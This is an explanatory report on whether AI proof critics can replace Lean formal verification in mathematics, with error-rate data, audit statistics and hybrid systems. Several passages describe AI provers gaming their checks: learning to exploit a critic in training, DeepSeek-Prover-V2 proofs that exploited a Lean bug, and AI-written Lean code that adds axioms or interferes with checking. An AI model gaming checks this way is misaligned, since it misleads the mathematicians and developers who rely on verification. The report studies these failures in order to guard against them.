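McBurnett describes the project as refereeing at a speed and depth that no journal could match. That seems right for this draft, but the effort would be hard to repeat for an ordinary paper. If ninety people each worked on it for just one hour a day over ten days, the total was 900 hours, enough for about a hundred normal referee reports. They volunteered because the draft concerned the most famous problem in mathematics.

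### AI review before publication

Authors can also use a critic before anyone else sees their paper. Google offered one to people submitting to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists at STOC 2026*, a Google Research blog post from December 2025, describes the trial. The tool returned comments within a day, and by the end of the trial authors had opted in more than 80% of submitted papers.

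The tool found calculation errors, misapplied inequalities and gaps in proofs. One group of authors learned that a simple mistake they had overlooked for months made their whole proof incorrect. In a survey of more than 120 participants, 97% said the feedback was helpful. Some reported that the tool invented problems or misread complicated notation and figures.

These results suggest that the tool is useful, but they do not measure its accuracy. The post gives no count of real errors and false alarms, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer the survey. Authors can't report errors that both they and the tool missed. To measure those, Google would have to follow the papers for years or have experts check a random sample in full.

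Other evidence on false alarms is mixed. In an essay that McBurnett quotes, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT call frontier models "already highly effective" at detecting errors and gaps in published papers. Etingof discloses that he has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July. Persiflage's experience was less favourable, and GPT-5.5's wrong rejections on *AdvancedMathBench* came almost entirely from excessive strictness. Both views can be correct, because a critic may find many real errors and still raise even more false alarms.

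If 10 of 100 submitted papers had a serious error, a critic with GPT-5.5's error rates from *AdvancedMathBench* would reject roughly 7 of the flawed papers (73%) and 19 of the sound ones (21%). Only about 28% of its warnings would be justified. That share may be higher in practice, because the benchmark used proofs that were hard to judge. But a research paper has many more steps than a benchmark proof, and a strict critic can object to any of them.

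How much these false alarms matter depends on who receives them. An author who knows the argument may be able to dismiss a mistaken objection in minutes, and even that objection can reveal a sentence that needs explaining. An editor would have to send the objection to a referee or back to the author. If editors automatically rejected all 26 flagged papers, they would turn away 19 sound ones and still let through three flawed ones that weren't flagged.

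### Results that depend on several checkers

Some recent results have been checked in more than one way. AI also produced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps every zero at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October, which set it apart from other recent AI proofs. A month later, the Lean proof of the full hypothesis confirmed the same statement for the zeta function by another route. The Lean proof did not check the earlier argument, so the evidence that the earlier argument is sound is still the experts' reading of it.

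Other results combine formal code with published mathematics. Within ten days of Alpöge's release, the company Axiom had extended his method to whole families of number systems, according to McBurnett. The extension assumes three published theorems, and a mistake in one of them could leave the conclusion unproved even if the Lean code is perfect. A formal result of this kind therefore depends partly on the referees who accepted the published papers.

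A proof's form largely determines who can check it. On 20 November, in a post that Torres summarises, Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced that day. One was a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids. Another was a readable but incomplete argument about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. The third was the Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Referees and critics can start on the first two immediately, but a kernel can check only the third.

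### Referees and critics compared

Referees and critics are the closest substitutes because both read informal proofs. The table is based on these cases and on the studies of refereeing, critic accuracy and training in earlier sections.

| | Human referees | Learned critics |
|---|---|---|
| Typical missed error | A faulty proof of a lemma that specialists expect to be true, or a missing case that no single referee had to check | A faulty step that the critic would also make, a gap that it fills without comment, or a proof of the wrong question |
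| Independence of errors | Partial: specialists check in different ways, but share expectations and trust the same well-known authors | Low when one model reads a proof repeatedly; different models can also miss the same flaw |
| Response to pressure from authors or provers | Referees often check trusted authors less closely, and a rejected author can try another journal | A prover can learn what earns a high score, or revise a proof until the critic accepts it |
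| Speed | Usually eight to ten hours of work for a paper, and years for the longest proofs | Minutes for a short proof, and hours for first reports on a 940-page draft |
| Correction after acceptance | Often slow: a reader has to find the error, the author has to concede it and the journal has to publish a notice | Developers can quickly run a better critic on every old proof, but flaws that it also misses remain until a person or a proof assistant exposes them |

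## When can a critic's verdict replace formal checking?

The answer depends mostly on what happens if the critic is wrong. Let e be the chance that a proof it has accepted is flawed, L the loss if people rely on that proof, and F the cost of checking it formally. If formal checking would catch the flaw, it is worth paying for when

e × L > F

The table lists five uses in order of L, starting with the smallest.

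| Use | What a false accept costs | Can people undo it? | Is the critic's verdict enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking drafts | Time spent reading a bad draft | Yes, by turning to the next one | Yes |
| Directing a referee's attention | The referee may skip a flawed passage | Usually, but slowly once the paper is out | Only for deciding where to look first |
| Rewarding a prover in training | The prover writes more proofs with the same flaw | Yes, if the developers notice and kept an earlier version | On problems the prover often solves, with regular audits |
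| Accepting a theorem that others will build on | Later papers inherit the error | Partly, by tracing every result that depends on it | Only provisionally |
| Certifying software whose failure does harm | Injury, theft or other damage | Often not | No |

### Ranking drafts and guiding referees

A critic that ranks proof attempts can do little harm as long as someone reads the one it ranks first. *LeanPRM* tested a small critic by having it choose one of 16 attempts at each of 30 olympiad problems. It chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for a random choice. The gain was small, but four commercial models judged proofs from the same collection much more accurately and would probably rank them better too. If nobody reads the chosen proof, the critic is in effect accepting it, and choosing the best-ranked of many attempts favours proofs with flaws that the critic misses.

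For referees, the errors a critic misses are more dangerous than its false alarms. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, read each paper eight times and still missed roughly 40% of the errors. The true share of missed errors may be higher, since the collection includes only errors that somebody found.

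The same researchers tested a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on 16 AI-written proofs from the second round of First Proof, in which referees had identified 24 errors. Using the researchers' method, the model found 66% of those errors, and 77% of its reports matched one of them. Such reports are well worth a referee's time, but a referee who read only the flagged passages would have missed about a third of the identified errors. Referees therefore still have to read the central argument, whether or not the critic has flagged it.

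### Rewarding a prover

A false accept does more harm during training, because it makes the prover more likely to write similar proofs. Developers can return to an earlier version of the prover, as LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers did, but first they have to notice the problem. They may also have to discard other models that learned from the flawed proofs. On problems at the edge of the prover's ability, training on a critic's scores can leave most accepted proofs wrong, so developers need another way to judge the results.

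Lean can supply the reward for some tasks. *JURY-RL* (2026) selects an answer by vote among a model's repeated attempts at a question, then uses a Lean proof to determine whether that answer earns the reward, because voting alone could reward a mistake that many attempts share.

Lean can also give partial credit, which might otherwise be a reason to prefer a critic. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, scored each step of a failed formal proof, treating the first error and everything after it as wrong. With 64 attempts per problem, training with these scores raised one prover's success rate from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of mostly contest problems. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, the rate hardly changed (from 19.1% to 19.0%).

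Formal rewards need protection too. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, an online discussion started by Rute (2025), Niels Voss recalled a case from April 2025. Some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean, were invalid because they exploited a bug in an old version of Lean. A routine command that lists a proof's axioms would have exposed the invalid proofs. Developers can run that command on every proof, but no comparable test reveals the flaws that a critic always misses.

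### Theorems that others use, and software

An error in a published theorem spreads to the papers that use it. If a paper relies on ten results that a critic accepted, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. With a 1% chance of error in each, it is about 90%. Mathematicians already accept some risk of error from refereed papers, and they can often repair the damage. It would therefore be reasonable to build on a result that only a critic has accepted if the new paper lists it as an assumption, so that readers know what to revisit if it turns out to be wrong.

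For a result as important as the Riemann hypothesis, a formal proof gives much better grounds for acceptance. The Lean and Mathlib communities could declare full confidence in it within a day because they have a trusted statement to compare with the proof. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma in a preprint is harder, because an average referee will struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the paper, even if the author is honest and helpful.

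A critic can help find bugs in safety-critical software, but its approval is no substitute for a formal proof. A low average error rate is not enough, because an attacker needs only one flaw and may search for it, and the damage may be permanent. Formal proofs are also becoming faster to produce. Slides from Lean's developers (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that manage digital assets. (A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data.) Sergey wrote 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days with help from Claude, and the estimate for the same work without AI was five to six months.

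A formal proof covers only what its theorem describes. The program lean-zip comes with a proof that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes a weekend of automated tests in which an AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on varied inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, supporting software that the program depends on but the theorem did not cover. Developers therefore need tests as well as proofs, and a critic could help look for bugs in the unverified parts.

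### What makes a critic's verdict safer to use?

A critic's verdict should not replace formal checking if the prover trained against that critic or revised its proofs until the critic accepted them, because the critic's published error rates don't apply to such proofs.

Correct proofs should also be common among those submitted, because the same critic's approval is much less reliable when most submissions are flawed. Its approval therefore means more for a routine lemma than for a famous open problem.

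The critic should identify where an error occurs, because a bare "incorrect" gives the author no specific claim to check. Barkallah and colleagues make errors easier to locate by having a model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks the modules one at a time. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two claims were far apart in the original proof, but the rewritten version put them in the same module, and the model caught the mistake.

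Checkable reports mainly protect against false rejects. If the critic finds nothing wrong, there is no report to check, so someone also has to audit a random sample of accepted proofs with a stronger method. That method could be a full expert reading or, if the question is only whether the theorem is true, a formal proof.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose that a share e of all accepted proofs is wrong, and auditors check n of them chosen at random. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. If they do find none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e that makes this chance 5%:

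(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) ≈ −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the bound is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, auditors need 299 clean audits, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is the first power of 0.99 below 0.05. The table gives the number of clean audits needed for other rates, and the expert time required if each audit takes as long as an ordinary referee report.

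| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Expert hours, at 8 to 10 per proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 232–290 |
| 5% | 59 | 472–590 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,392–2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 23,960–29,950 |

A good critic can easily fail a test that requires 299 clean audits. If 0.5% of the proofs it accepts are wrong, all 299 audits will be clean only 22% of the time. Auditors who allow for one error need 473 audits to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. They have to choose the number of audits in advance, because if they keep adding audits until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

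The calculation also assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60%, then 299 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. Using a second critic as the auditor is especially questionable, because the errors left in accepted proofs are ones the first critic missed, and critics tend to miss the same errors.

#### When the prover changes

An audit's result applies only to the set of proofs that the auditors sampled. Suppose one accepted proof in 1,000 contains a particular hidden flaw. A sample of 299 will contain no such proof about three times in four, so the critic will probably pass the audit. If further training of the prover then makes the flaw appear in one accepted proof in five, the earlier audit cannot detect the change, because it included none of the retrained prover's work. The auditors therefore need a fresh sample after each substantial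 round of training, and whenever the developers change the search procedure or move to a new area of mathematics, since any of these can change which proofs the critic accepts.

#### When some proofs are easier to formalise

Auditors who use Lean may be tempted to choose proofs that are easy to formalise. Suppose that, of 1,000 accepted proofs, 700 are in areas that Lean's library covers well and 300 are in areas where it lacks the necessary definitions. If 0.1% of the first group and 10% of the second are wrong, the overall error rate is about 3%. But auditors who checked 299 proofs from the first group would find no errors about three times in four, and would then wrongly conclude that the overall rate is below 1%.

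Dropping the proofs that auditors fail to formalise is just as misleading. Nobody can complete a valid formal proof of a false theorem, so an audit that counts only completed formalisations will almost never find one. Auditors should draw the random sample first and account for every proof in it. If they formalise 279 of 299 and can't resolve the other 20, the cautious approach is to count those 20 as errors, which raises the upper bound from 1% to nearly 10%. An expert could lower it again by reading the 20 proofs.

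### Combining critics with Lean

#### Formalising only the doubtful steps

A critic can choose the steps that most need a formal check. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, built a system that works roughly as follows:

1. A model splits the proof into small inferences and scores how suspicious each one looks.
2. The system selects the earliest suspicious inference and some of those just before it.
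3. It writes each selected inference as a separate claim and translates the claim into Lean.
4. A model checks whether the translation matches the original claim.
5. If it does, the system tries to prove the claim or, if the claim looks wrong, to refute it. If neither succeeds in time, it records the result as inconclusive.

The fourth step matters because a translation can turn a false claim into a true one. Suppose a proof says that x² ≥ x for every positive real number x. This is false when x is 1/2. But if the Lean version makes x a natural number, the claim becomes true and the kernel will accept it. Wang and colleagues score each translation between 0 and 1 with

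S = √(P × C) × H

P measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, C does the same for the conclusion, and H is an overall judgement that also covers changed objects and reversed implications. In the example, the conclusion is intact but the number system has changed. With invented scores of 0.25 for P, 1 for C and 0.5 for H, S is 0.25. When a score is too low, the system revises the translation before attempting a proof.

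Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs. For each one, it had to recognise that the proof was correct or identify the first wrong step.

| Method, all using GPT-5.4 | Proofs judged exactly right (of 350) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the proof directly | 253 |
| Full system | 285 |
| With a much looser check of the translations | 248 |
| Without splitting the proof into small inferences | 213 |

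With the looser check, the system did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 alone, so adding Lean without checking statement fidelity didn't help. On 200 university-level proofs, the full system was exactly right on 84.5%, against 75% for direct reading. An older model, GPT-4o, wrote all the test proofs, and a stronger prover's mistakes may be harder to find. A more basic limit of the design is that Lean may never check the faulty step if no step looks suspicious to the model.

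To check that each step was translated correctly into Lean, *HERMES* (2025) translates the Lean statement back into prose and has a model compare it with the original step. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) also translates the Lean code back, but hides its comments so that the translating model has to rely on the code itself. It adds numerical tests and a check for vacuous statements, such as "if n is both even and odd, then n is prime," which is easy to prove because no number meets the condition.

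#### Screening proofs before formalisation

*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system in which a critic questions an informal proof until it has no further objections. Other agents then break the proof into small steps and write the Lean code. This is one of the safest ways to use a critic, because Lean's kernel still has to accept the final proof. A false accept by the critic mostly wastes computing time.

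#### Training critics with Lean

Lean can label the steps of a prose proof, but a step that fails in Lean isn't necessarily wrong. In *LeanPRM*, a model wrote every step in both prose and Lean without seeing Lean's response. Claude Opus 5 then checked a sample of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of those 20 probably failed because of a mistake in the Lean code.

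The researchers removed the kinds of failure that most often came from the code. In each of the two largest remaining categories, Claude still judged 13 of 30 steps labeled wrong to be sound. A critic trained on these labels may therefore learn to reject valid steps. Claude can also be wrong, so these audits give only a rough idea of how noisy the labels are.

#### Holding back a second critic

Developers can train a prover against one critic and keep a second out of training to detect signs of reward hacking. If the two critics begin to disagree more often, the prover may have learned to exploit the one it was trained against. Continued agreement is weaker evidence that it has not, because critics can make mistakes on the same proofs. *LeanPRM* reports that four commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI all mislabelled at least one step in each of the same 26 proofs, out of a test set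 of 200. Given their average error rates, fewer than one such proof would be expected if the models erred independently. They clearly did not, though some of the 26 proofs may have had wrong reference labels and others may have been hard.

Developers also have to keep the second critic out of every decision about the prover. If they repeatedly use its scores to choose which version of the prover to keep, they will gradually select for proofs that score well with it too.

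### Should mathematicians formalise whenever they can?

Kevin Buzzard argues that formal methods reduce a long argument to a few questions that other people can check. In his post on the Xena blog, he rejects both the view that any paper with Lean code must be correct and the view that kernel bugs and reward hacking make such code almost worthless. Once someone has confirmed the statement and run the checks, readers don't have to judge the millions of lines of code themselves. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) adds that expert review of informal proofs will not keep up as AI-written arguments become harder to follow, whereas with formalisation, people need to check only that the statement is the theorem they meant.

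Terence Tao gave similar advice in February 2026, based on the experience of the website that tracks Erdős's problems. He wrote that a Lean proof, used correctly, can provide extremely high confidence, but that one written by an AI system without supervision from a Lean expert may be worthless. The code may add axioms or interfere with the checking, or a subtle error in the statement may let the proof succeed on a technicality. The risk is greater if AI also wrote the statement. Such technicalities are common in informal proofs too. Among Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems that people graded, a quarter were technically correct but missed the intended question.

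Barkallah and colleagues argue for informal critics. Formal libraries lack many of the definitions that current research needs, and in May 2026 they wrote that formalising a research result could take months or years of expert effort. A critic can read a paper straight away and follow its references to known results and standard techniques. The researchers accept that their method does not guarantee correctness, and they recommend formalisation where it is feasible. Their argument is strongest in subjects where even stating the theorem formally would be a large project, because a critic that finds two thirds of the errors there is much better than no check at all.

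According to Physics World, the mathematician and writer David Bessis argues that checking AI proofs in Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from them, because people can't always read the result. That is a good reason to ask for a readable proof as well as the Lean one, but it doesn't make a critic's verdict on the readable proof more reliable.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by strong supporters of formalisation, welcomes a large coordinated effort but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. For example, a subtly wrong definition in a shared library could change the meaning of every theorem that uses it, and the kernel would still accept the proofs.

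The evidence so far supports Buzzard and Tao's view that, for results others will rely on, a critic's approval is a poor reason to skip the formal proof if a faithful formal statement can be written. Where the definitions needed for that statement don't yet exist, people can use a critic together with expert readers, but they should describe the result as informally checked.

### What changes as formalisation gets cheaper?

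As formalisation takes less work, F falls and formal checking becomes worthwhile for less important results. Suppose a paper that a critic has accepted has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an error would waste 200 hours of other mathematicians' time. The expected loss is 10 hours, so formalising the paper is worthwhile if it takes five hours of expert work but not if it takes 100.

Formal checking is already getting easier for individual researchers. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Introducing the post, Buzzard wrote that he would probably not have believed it in 2024. Large projects have become faster too. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last entry on a twenty-year-old list of 100 theorems that people had set out to formalise.

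Formal checking will still take human time, because someone has to check that the formal statement matches the paper. If that takes an expert ten hours, formal checking would not be worthwhile for a result whose expected loss from an undetected error is five hours, even if writing the formal proof took no effort. Critics can reduce this time by pointing out possible mismatches. They will also remain useful for checking the prose proof, since a formal proof of the same theorem may use a different argument.

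Easier formalisation may make a critic's approval less reliable for the proofs that remain unformalised. Suppose 90 of 100 proofs are correct, and a critic accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the flawed ones. About 99% of the proofs it accepts are then correct. If AI systems formalise 80 of the correct proofs, the critic is left with 20, of which only 10 are correct. The share of accepted proofs that are correct falls to about 90%, so the same critic's approval is about eight times as likely to be wrong.
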